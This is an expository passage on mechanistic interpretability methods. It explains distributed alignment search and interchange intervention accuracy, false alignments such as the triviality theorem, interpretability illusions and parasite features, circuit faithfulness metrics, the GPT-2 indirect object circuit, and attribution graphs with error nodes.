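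Unlike a linear probe, DAS gains nothing from a direction that predicts the variable but has no effect on the output.

### Hierarchical equality, layer by layer

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on small ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on the same task as the XNOR circuit. Each object was a random vector, and the trained networks always answered correctly, even for objects that were not in the training data. They compared three causal models. One computes the relation within each pair, another computes only the first pair's relation before the final step, and the last only stores the first object. All three give the right answer on every input, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them.

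The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 neurons per layer and 8 dimensions per variable. Guessing would give about 0.5. The last row uses groups of neighbouring neurons instead of a rotation.

| Causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations within both pairs | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Relation within the first pair | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
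| Both relations, best groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The first layer fits the psychologists' hypothesis perfectly, but only after a rotation. The two variables, with 8 dimensions each, fill the entire layer, which might make the perfect score less impressive, but the IIA was still 0.97 with only 2 dimensions each.

The search probably failed to find the best rotation for the second row, which scored 0.90. A rotation that lets a researcher swap either relation separately also works for the first relation alone, so a score near 1.00 should have been possible. Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result. An IIA is therefore the score of the best alignment found, and a better one may exist.

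These scores are on the training pairs, but the risk of overfitting is small. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers, which is 64 here, and the researchers had 640,000 training pairs. Sutter and colleagues later repeated the experiment with held-out pairs and again found that rotations worked much less well in the third layer. They suggest that the information is still there but has become hard to manipulate with a linear map.

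Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. DAS did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small, but its score rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large random layer contains so many directions that some happen to change the output in the right way.

### An entailment variable with two words inside

Geiger and colleagues tested whether a variable has parts by training a second rotation inside the subspace that the first rotation had found. In the equality network, they asked whether half of the subspace for "the first pair matches" held the identity of the first object. The IIA was 0.51, so they concluded that the network stores the relation itself.

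The same test gave a different result for BERT. The researchers had trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication. The causal model had one variable for whether the first of the two differing words implies the second, and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. At layer 9 of 12, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, the IIA was 1.00.

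But the subspace for "the first word implies the second" could be split into two smaller subspaces that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the original subspace was a "data structure" containing two words. Later layers could still compute the relation from those words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from a pair of stored words. So even a perfect IIA may not show what the network has already computed at that layer.

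### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. They prompted it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices. For the range 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, for instance, the correct answer is "Yes" for 3.50 and "No" for 9.50. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

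Ordinary DAS requires researchers to try different values of k by hand, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) points out. Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS learns k along with the rotation. Each rotated entry gets a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it comes from the source, and training gradually pushes the weights to 0 or 1.

The study compared four causal models that all solve the task perfectly but can predict different answers after a swap. For example, suppose the base has the range 1.30 to 8.55 and the amount 3.50, and the source has the range 4 to 9 and the amount 5. If the variable is "the amount is above the lower price", it is true in both, so swapping it should leave the answer at "Yes". If the variable is the range itself, the swap should make Alpaca compare 3.50 with the range 4 to 9 and answer "No".

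| Variable | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85 is a rough ceiling for these scores, because the causal models are always correct. An intervention can exceed it by putting Alpaca in a state that leads to the correct answer when its own state would not. Only the two hypotheses about comparing the amount with a boundary reached this ceiling. The comparisons were clearest around layer 10, at a position shortly after the amount, and in later layers appeared at the last token before the answer. Each variable occupied only 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions.

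The low score for the range counts only against Alpaca carrying the range as a single variable from the amount onwards, and leaves open how it stores the range before that. The prompt gives the range before the amount, but Wu and colleagues searched for variables only from the amount onwards, apart from one earlier token as a control. Alpaca must store the two prices somewhere to compare anything with them, and attention could retrieve them from earlier positions that the swap did not change.

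The strongest results came from using an alignment in a new setting. A rotation learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 reached an IIA of 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy there. In other tests, the best IIA was 0.83 both when the researchers added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. With "True" or "False", the alignment got worse only near the output, where the model selects the word.

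Wu and colleagues also ran the search on the first layer of a model with random parameters. The IIA reached 69%, slightly above the 66% expected from always giving the most common answer. It fell to 0% in all the new settings and on a model with different random parameters. The transfer tests thus showed that the alignment was due to chance, which a single IIA might not have revealed.

### What a high score takes for granted

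Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. The BERT result supports a narrower claim, that over the tested inputs, swapping this subspace at this place changes the output as swapping the variable would. Even this claim depends on several choices the researcher made before the search began.

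DAS can test only the causal models that researchers have already proposed, and several can pass at once. In Alpaca, the model with one boundary and the model with two both did well. These results are compatible because the first model is the second with a variable left out. The simpler model's higher score does not make it the better explanation, because it leaves more of the computation unexplained, and Wu and colleagues found that aligning several variables at once is harder.

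The researcher also chooses where in the network to search and how many dimensions to allow. With more dimensions, the search is more likely to find an alignment that works by accident. For one Alpaca variable with 200 to 400 dimensions, the formula k(d − k) gives roughly 0.8 to 1.5 million adjustable numbers, compared with 64 in the equality network. Testing on held-out pairs is therefore essential in large models.

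*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in arithmetic with four-digit numbers, training on 1,024 pairs for each of two versions of a model. On 64 held-out pairs, swapping the learned subspace between inputs produced the exact predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in one version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other. The models may still have a carry variable. The search may have needed more data or a different location, or the carry may not lie in a linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence in "onion" representations, where a vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the position, so no rotation separates the two variables.

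An IIA is an average over a chosen set of inputs. The hand-built XNOR network scores 100% on whole numbers from 0 to 199. If the inputs are random real numbers between 0 and 1, one difference is more than 199 times the other about 0.7% of the time, so the score would still be above 99%. On a set of only these cases, the network would be wrong every time. A researcher who cares about rare failures would do better to look for the worst case than to report the average.

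Geiger and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence that aligned variables can help predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find them. In one example, the price-range task uses Turkish lira instead of dollars. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an existing algorithm. If the aligned variable takes the right value for an amount in lira, a researcher has reason to expect the right answer and can check this prediction without knowing the answer in advance.

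## When a causal alignment passes its test and is still wrong

A causal alignment can have perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even when the network doesn't compute the variable in question, because gradient descent optimized the alignment map for this score. The map may succeed by doing part of the computation itself, or by connecting parts of the network that don't normally interact.

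An unrestricted map can always succeed in this way. Rotations and other linear maps are much more restricted, but they can produce false alignments too.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved their theorem about unrestricted maps from five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable. Texts qualify because they are finite strings of tokens, and so do digital images.
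2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer preserves all the information in the input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would make the rest of the network produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. It has a separate neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
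5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random parameters, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, since a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

The earlier example with pairs of objects shows the main idea of the proof. The base is A, A, B, C, the source is D, E, F, F, and the variable B1 records whether the first pair matches. By the second assumption, the activation identifies the input. An invertible map can therefore re-express the base's activation as two items, the value of B1 and a code for the whole input:

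(1, "AABC")

The swap replaces the 1 with the source's value, which gives

(0, "AABC")

No input produces this combination, because A always matches A. The map can therefore assign it any unused activation, including one that makes the rest of the network output "true", as the causal model predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The first helps ensure that there are enough of them, since only countably many combinations have to be placed in a continuous space. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

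The network contributes very little to this result. It preserves the input and outputs "true" for some activations and "false" for others, while the alignment map stores the algorithm.

### Perfect scores for untrained models

The theorem shows that these maps exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps made from reversible neural networks, whose layers can be run backwards exactly. In the small network for judging pairs of objects, the new maps aligned the relations within the pairs almost perfectly in every layer, including the third, where rotations had done much worse. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random parameters.

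The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue texts like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The causal model uses one variable to record whether the first or second name is repeated, then outputs the other name.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but the complex maps aligned the algorithm with the 31-million and 70-million models. They also aligned it perfectly with untrained models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An algorithm cannot explain how a model does a task that the model cannot do, so a high IIA with a complex map is no evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

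Surprisingly, the small models aligned less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, small models' activations are confined to a narrow range of directions, which makes the information harder to extract with the map.

For one algorithm, which stores the first object and compares it with the others only at the end, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were too small, since further experiments suggested that the first object's identity was still present in the activations. The map probably has more to learn for this algorithm than for the others, because the right answer after a swap depends on whether the new first object equals the base input's second object, and the map has to cover every such pair. Geiger and colleagues remark that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn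 the required interventions, but this is true only of this algorithm, since the maps did learn the other two.

The complexity of the map may be more informative than its score. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA followed the model's accuracy fairly closely. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model represents the variable linearly, but say they cannot justify that formally. Researchers debating probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and never settled it.

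### Triviality arguments in philosophy

Philosophers met a version of this problem decades earlier. On a simple theory of computation, a physical system implements a program if someone can match its states with the program's states so that both go through the same sequence. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that almost anything would then implement almost any program. Suppose a program goes through the states P, Q, P, and a rock goes through the slightly different physical states r1, r2, r3. If we match P with "r1 or r3" and Q with r2, the rock implements the program according to this theory.

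David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires more than a matching sequence of states. The program's state must have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect each other as the components do, even in situations that never arise. The labels on the rock's history meet none of these conditions.

Geiger and colleagues point out that the 2025 theorem is a stronger triviality argument, because causal abstraction already includes demands like Chalmers's. It requires each variable to have its own coordinates and interventions on them to have the right effects. These demands don't block the theorem, because the map determines the coordinates. Requiring the variables to be physical parts, such as neurons, would prevent this, but it would also rule out the network in which a 20-degree rotation hid the two bits.

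Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They keep a definition of implementation that allows any invertible map, and argue that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. Even a contrived map lets a researcher control the network's output, and the proof can be read as instructions for building one. But the proof gives no reason to expect the same variables to work on new inputs.

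This position is consistent, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than most interpretability researchers intend. The stronger claim requires a further condition, usually that only rotations are allowed.

### A direction made of two unrelated halves

A rotation cannot store a table of answers, so the theorem does not apply to rotations. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping activations along a single direction can also mislead.

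Suppose one model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Consider two directions in the space of an MLP block's neurons. The first is *disconnected*, meaning that it differs between the prompts but nothing later in the model reads it. The second is *dormant*. It would push the output towards "Paris" if positive and "Rome" if negative, but it is zero on both prompts. In these coordinates, the activations are

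Eiffel Tower: (1, 0)

Colosseum: (−1, 0)

This block has no influence on the choice of city, which the model works out elsewhere. Swapping the block's whole activation would therefore change nothing. Now suppose a researcher swaps only the value along v = (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the two directions. The projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the Colosseum activation becomes

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

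The dormant direction is now active and pushes the model towards "Paris", even though the difference came from the disconnected direction. A search for directions that produce the right output can find v, and the researcher may conclude that the block stores the landmark's location.

This can happen in many ways in an MLP block. If W₂ turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, the activations can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the block's output. Makelov and colleagues found an example in the name task. DAS produced a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode a name's position, although earlier analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing.

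They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, which they consider less prone to the illusion. They confirmed the direction's role with experiments on the intermediate steps as well as the final output.

The illusion may explain why a fact can be edited even in layers where it does not seem to be stored. Such an edit makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the model gives, for example, a new location for a landmark. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to this kind of edit. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, so we can't infer from a successful edit where the fact is stored.

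### Is the illusion an illusion?

Swapping along (1, −1)/√2 turns the Colosseum activation into (0, −1), which pushes towards "Rome". One could therefore also interpret the block as containing two variables for the landmark whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle. But they expect such a pair in every MLP layer between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream, and find it implausible that all of these are real variables.

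Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition can also classify intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments.

They argue that a genuine variable can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose an earlier layer writes the location to both coordinates, so that the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while later layers still read only the second. The variable lies along (1, 1)/√2, as before, and half of that direction is disconnected. Rejecting every direction with a large disconnected part would rule out this variable.

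The reply is right that a disconnected part proves nothing by itself. But dropping that part and swapping only the second coordinate easily distinguishes the two examples. This swap changes −1 to 1 in the genuine case and still has the full effect, whereas in the illusory case it replaces 0 with 0 and has no effect. Swapping the whole activation also works only in the genuine case. Reporting only the IIA of the learned direction omits both checks.

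### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader problem, in which neither half of the false variable has to be disconnected or dormant. It starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The experiment adds one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

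No English speaker follows a rule of using "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. The model doesn't follow it either, and outputs "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". An alignment can still make the model appear to have a variable for this rule.

A linear map that is not a rotation can have different vectors for reading and writing a variable. If r is the reading vector and w the writing vector, the swap is

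h′ = h_base + (r · h_source − r · h_base)w

where r · w = 1. Let the first coordinate be the new gender neuron, and let the second control the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". Choose r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so that the swap reads gender but writes both gender and number.

| Activation | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −1 | is |
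| "The man", with the value from "The woman" | 1 | 1 | are |
| "The woman", with the value from "The man" | −1 | −3 | is |

Every swap gives the output that the invented rule predicts, and swaps between two masculine or two feminine subjects don't change the output, so the IIA is 100% even though the model does not follow the rule.

Sutter and colleagues define two kinds of direction in general terms. A *discriminative direction* separates inputs by some property, with projections above a threshold d for every input that has the property and below −d for every input that lacks it. A *steering direction* controls the output, so the network gives one answer whenever the projection is above a threshold s and the other whenever it is below −s. A *parasite feature* is an alignment that uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction, although the two are causally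 unrelated in the model.

Suppose the two directions are orthogonal, and the map turns each unit of difference along the discriminative direction into λ units of movement along the steering direction. Inputs from different groups differ by at least 2d, and moving any activation across to the other answer takes at most M + s, where M is the largest steering projection. Inputs from the same group differ by at most some spread, and swaps between them should not carry an activation across its nearest threshold. The map therefore needs

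λ × 2d > M + s

λ × spread < smallest distance to a threshold

If the groups are tight enough, some λ satisfies both conditions, and the false alignment is perfect.

A rotation has to read and write along the same vector, and this restricts λ. In the example, the best rotation moves the number coordinate by half the gender difference, from −1 to 0, which is not quite enough. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3, the same rotation would move the number coordinate from −1 to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also find parasites under stricter conditions of this kind.

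### False agreement and false carrying

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They rotated the activation, then applied an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. They measured how much a swap raised the log odds of the predicted kind of verb.

Sutter and colleagues easily found an alignment for the invented agreement rule in pythia-1b. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap using the more flexible map raised the odds of the predicted verb form over the other about 17-fold, compared with about 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better than the more flexible map, raising the odds more than 12-fold. The researchers leave open why, but mention the possibility that rotations find parasites in this model.

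Nobody would propose the agreement rule as an explanation, so that parasite is harmless. The addition experiment looks for a variable that researchers had proposed, the carry. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits sum to more than 9, so a 1 carries over to the tens. If a model has a carry variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer to 81. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, but earlier work had failed to find this variable with rotations. The slightly more flexible maps found an alignment that worked almost every time.

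Three further tests suggest that it was a parasite:

- Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the learned plane. Carrying and non-carrying problems were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. When they did the same for genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms.
- Removing the plane from the activations lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at about 99.1%.
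- They trained new maps to make the same carry information change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9 instead of 10. All of these worked at least 96.6% of the time.

The last test is the most convincing. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when the ones digits carry. If an alignment for that rule works as well as one for the correct rule, success with the correct rule is no evidence that the model uses it. The ablation is weaker evidence, because other parts of the model may compensate for the missing plane.

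Llama may still represent a carry variable in a way that these maps cannot capture. The classification as a parasite also depends on the two directions being causally unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues do not have an exact definition of that. For gender and verb number, the meanings are enough to tell that they are unrelated. A carry should change the answer by 10, so meaning alone cannot show that the directions are unrelated in that case, and the classification rests on the geometry and the extra tests.

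### Linear maps and new inputs

The 2025 theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but parasites and the illusion, which needs only one direction, are still possible. The restriction may also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, as in the "onion" representations of small recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear map, so the restriction may exclude little in practice. But this is weak evidence when most searches use linear maps.

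Geiger and colleagues put more weight on predicting what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by comparing the relation within each pair, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows once they can tell "up" from "down".

This requirement works well against the most flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested their complex maps for the name task on names outside the training data, the IIA was low, as we would expect if the maps had stored answers for the training names.

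Parasites can pass the same test. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* had Llama classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The researchers trained an alignment in which the topic decided the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that did not appear in training, swapping in the topic still made the predicted answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

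This is to be expected. The direction that separates food from entertainment works for new nouns, and the direction that controls the answer works for new sentences, so a false link between them works for both. Testing on new words checks the two directions but not the link between them, which is the false part.

A better test is whether the variable predicts what the model does when nobody intervenes. The invented agreement rule fails, because it predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter" and the model produces "is". The carry alignment passes, but it would do so whatever method Llama used, because Llama usually adds correctly. Llama's mistakes would be more informative. If Llama omits a carry, a genuine carry variable should often have the wrong value, as Harding's condition on misrepresentation would suggest. But at 99.1% accuracy, a thousand problems provide only about nine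 mistakes.

### Staying within the usual range

Another proposal is to accept only interventions that leave activations in their usual range. This would rule out the Eiffel Tower example, where the swap activates a direction that is zero on both prompts. Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) call activations that a model does not normally produce *divergent*. They distinguish harmless cases, which only affect directions that the rest of the network doesn't use, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

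The check is less reliable against the other failures. In the proof of the theorem, the map needs an unused activation that gives the right answer. There will usually be one extremely close to an activation that some ordinary input produces, because a tiny change rarely alters the output. A parasite may stay within the usual range. In the table above, giving "The man" the value from "The woman" produces (1, 1), the activation one would expect for "The women". The reverse swap produces −3 for number, which looks unusual, but a researcher who checked only average distances could miss it. Sutter and colleagues note more generally that an intervention may lead to a state the model often reaches, but never from these inputs.

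### Keeping whole blocks together

The most recent proposal concerns which changes of coordinates preserve a variable's meaning. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies variables that occupy a *block*, here a group of coordinates rather than a transformer component. Some methods can identify each block as a whole but not the coordinates inside it. Two training runs may then split four coordinates into the same two pairs but represent each pair differently.

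Their theorem starts from a correct alignment in which every high-level variable has its own block. A change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve all such alignments if it changes each block separately, in any invertible way, and then at most reorders the coordinates. Every other change breaks at least one of them. A two-bit example shows how:

y1 = x1 XOR x2

y2 = x2

where XOR is 1 if the bits differ. Setting x1 to 0 is a simple intervention in the old coordinates. In the new ones, it means copying y2 into y1, because y1 equals x2 when x1 is 0. This is the problem of the recoded XNOR circuit again, where imitating an intervention on the original meant changing the wiring.

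Mixing blocks is sometimes harmless. For example, if a high-level variable is x1 XOR x2, XORing a third bit into both x1 and x2 leaves the variable unchanged, because the two changes cancel. The theorem is about what a researcher can rely on without knowing which variable the block carries.

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two known pairs of factors. They trained eleven autoencoders and kept the five that reconstructed the data well. When they edited a block in one of these and translated the edit into the coordinates of the other four, the intended factor changed with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction.

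For causal alignment, this supports intervening on whole blocks without interpreting the individual coordinates inside them. Using whole blocks might also help against parasites. If a method found the blocks without reference to any causal hypothesis, and put gender in one block and number in another, an alignment restricted to whole blocks could not join them. But this protection depends on having the right blocks, and the theorem assumes both the blocks and a correct alignment, so it gives no way to distinguish a genuine variable from a parasite that already occupies its own block. Zaghw and colleagues list finding the blocks and testing the approach on real networks among the main open problems.

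## Circuits as units

A parasite feature joins two quantities that the network never connects. Researchers can look for false links like this by using circuits as units, because a circuit includes the connections between its nodes. A claim about a circuit is therefore partly a claim about which nodes affect which.

This changes how researchers identify a node, because a node's role in a circuit depends on what feeds into it and what uses its output. In the XNOR example, B1 and D1 have the same value on every input, so researchers could not distinguish them by listing the inputs that activate them. They can distinguish them with a wiring diagram, where only B1 has an arrow to the output.

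A circuit can be no better than the nodes researchers choose for it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list circuits built from whole layers, attention heads, neurons, subspaces and sparse features. If a variable is spread over five heads that also perform other computations, a circuit built from heads will include those computations too.

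### Finding a circuit

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes a typical search. The researcher collects pairs of prompts, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", and chooses a measure m of the behaviour, in this case the model's score for "have" minus its score for "has".

The direct way to score a node is to do an interchange intervention between the two prompts and record the change in m. This takes a separate run for every node. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which m changes as the node's value v changes:

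score = (v on the first prompt − v on the second) × ∂m/∂v

If v is 2 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and the gradient is 0.4, the score is 0.6. One backward pass gives the gradients for all nodes.

The estimate can be badly wrong where the network is not close to linear. Suppose an attention head gives two positions the scores 10 and 0, so that softmax puts a weight of 0.99995 on the first. Changing the 10 to 0 would lower this weight by about 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of less than 0.0005. *Integrated gradients* reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and replacement values.

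The researcher then keeps the k highest-scoring nodes, replaces the activations of all other nodes with their averages, and checks on new prompts whether the behaviour persists. Researchers can score edges in the same way.

Two formulas summarise the result. The measure's value is m(full) for the intact network, m(circuit) when everything outside the circuit is ablated, m(rest) when only the circuit is ablated, and m(nothing) when every node is ablated.

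Faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full) − m(nothing))

Completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(full) − m(nothing))

Suppose the intact network scores 4.0, the fully ablated network 0.5, and the circuit alone 3.65. Faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the network without the circuit scores 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite its name.

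The second formula detects omissions that the first misses. In the network that copies one bit to A and B and outputs "A or B", a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But B still produces the right output after the researcher sets A to 0, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible score.

### The indirect object circuit

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers have studied this circuit more than any other in a language model. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works in roughly three stages. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information at the end of the sentence to make a last group, the *name movers*, attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to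 "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Ablating the middle group of heads makes the model worse at the task, which shows that they are involved. But a researcher can only say what they do after tracing their connections and finding that their output changes where the name movers attend.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over similar sentences that contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, including that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. With averages over ordinary text, the circuit would have had to explain both. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation.

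A comparison of seven earlier studies identified six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation, including the kind of node, the replacement value and the token positions to ablate. No two of the studies had made all the same choices. One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. This leaves every connection between the circuit's nodes working, including those that aren't part of the circuit, so the score is weak evidence about whether the specified edges are correct.

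The result also depends on whether the formula subtracts a baseline. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's score by the full model's without subtracting m(nothing), the score of the fully ablated network. In the invented example this gives 3.65/4.0 = 0.91, almost the same as before. If m(nothing) were 3.0, this ratio would still be 0.91, but the formula with a baseline would give (3.65 − 3.0)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 0.65.

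Miller and colleagues found that seemingly small changes of this kind often greatly affected the scores for this circuit and two others. A faithfulness score of 0.9 therefore means little unless the researcher also says what replaced the missing parts.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues also found heads in GPT-2 that copy the name mainly when the usual name-mover heads are disabled. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which this compensation was partial and varied from input to input.

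Compensation distorts both the search for a circuit and the test of it. Suppose a head adds 3 to the measure, and a backup head adds 2 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the measure by only 1, so the search may leave it out of the circuit even though it normally accounts for most of the measure. If the researcher includes the first head but leaves out the backup, ablating the circuit activates the backup, and completeness gets worse.

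Adding the backup to the circuit improves the score, but the circuit then contains a part that does little when the network is undamaged. Whether to include it depends on the researcher's goal. Someone trying to disable a dangerous ability needs to include the backups, but someone explaining how the network normally produces a single answer could leave them out.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

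*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), presents a method for tracing how a model produces its answer to a particular prompt. The method uses *cross-layer transcoders* to get the circuit's nodes. These resemble the transcoders described earlier, except that each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitation of the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

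Replacing the MLP blocks with these imitations gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions.

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so each prompt gets its own *local* replacement model. This model keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at the values the original model had on that prompt. It also adds an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and its imitation. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly.

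Freezing these parts also makes the influences easy to add. If a latent has activation a and its connection to a later latent has weight w, the edge between them is a × w. The later latent's input, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, edges of 1.0 and −0.3 from two latents and 0.2 from an error term give an input of 0.9. The resulting *attribution graph* has nodes for active latents, the words of the prompt, errors and possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and causes a 20% drop in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains.

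One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through latents that promote the word's first letter, then through others that promote "DAG". "National" hardly appears, although it presumably matters. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show because the method freezes attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

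The exact match with the original output is not evidence that the graph is accurate, because the error terms guarantee it. If the transcoder produced only zeros, the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP block and the match would still be perfect. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where their values come from. If a researcher changes an earlier latent, the error terms in the local model stay the same, but the corresponding part of the real network might change.

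The graph therefore explains the local replacement model and is a hypothesis about the original model. To test this hypothesis, Ameisen and colleagues pushed the original model's activations along a latent's direction and checked whether other latents and the output changed as the graph predicted. They report that the results generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

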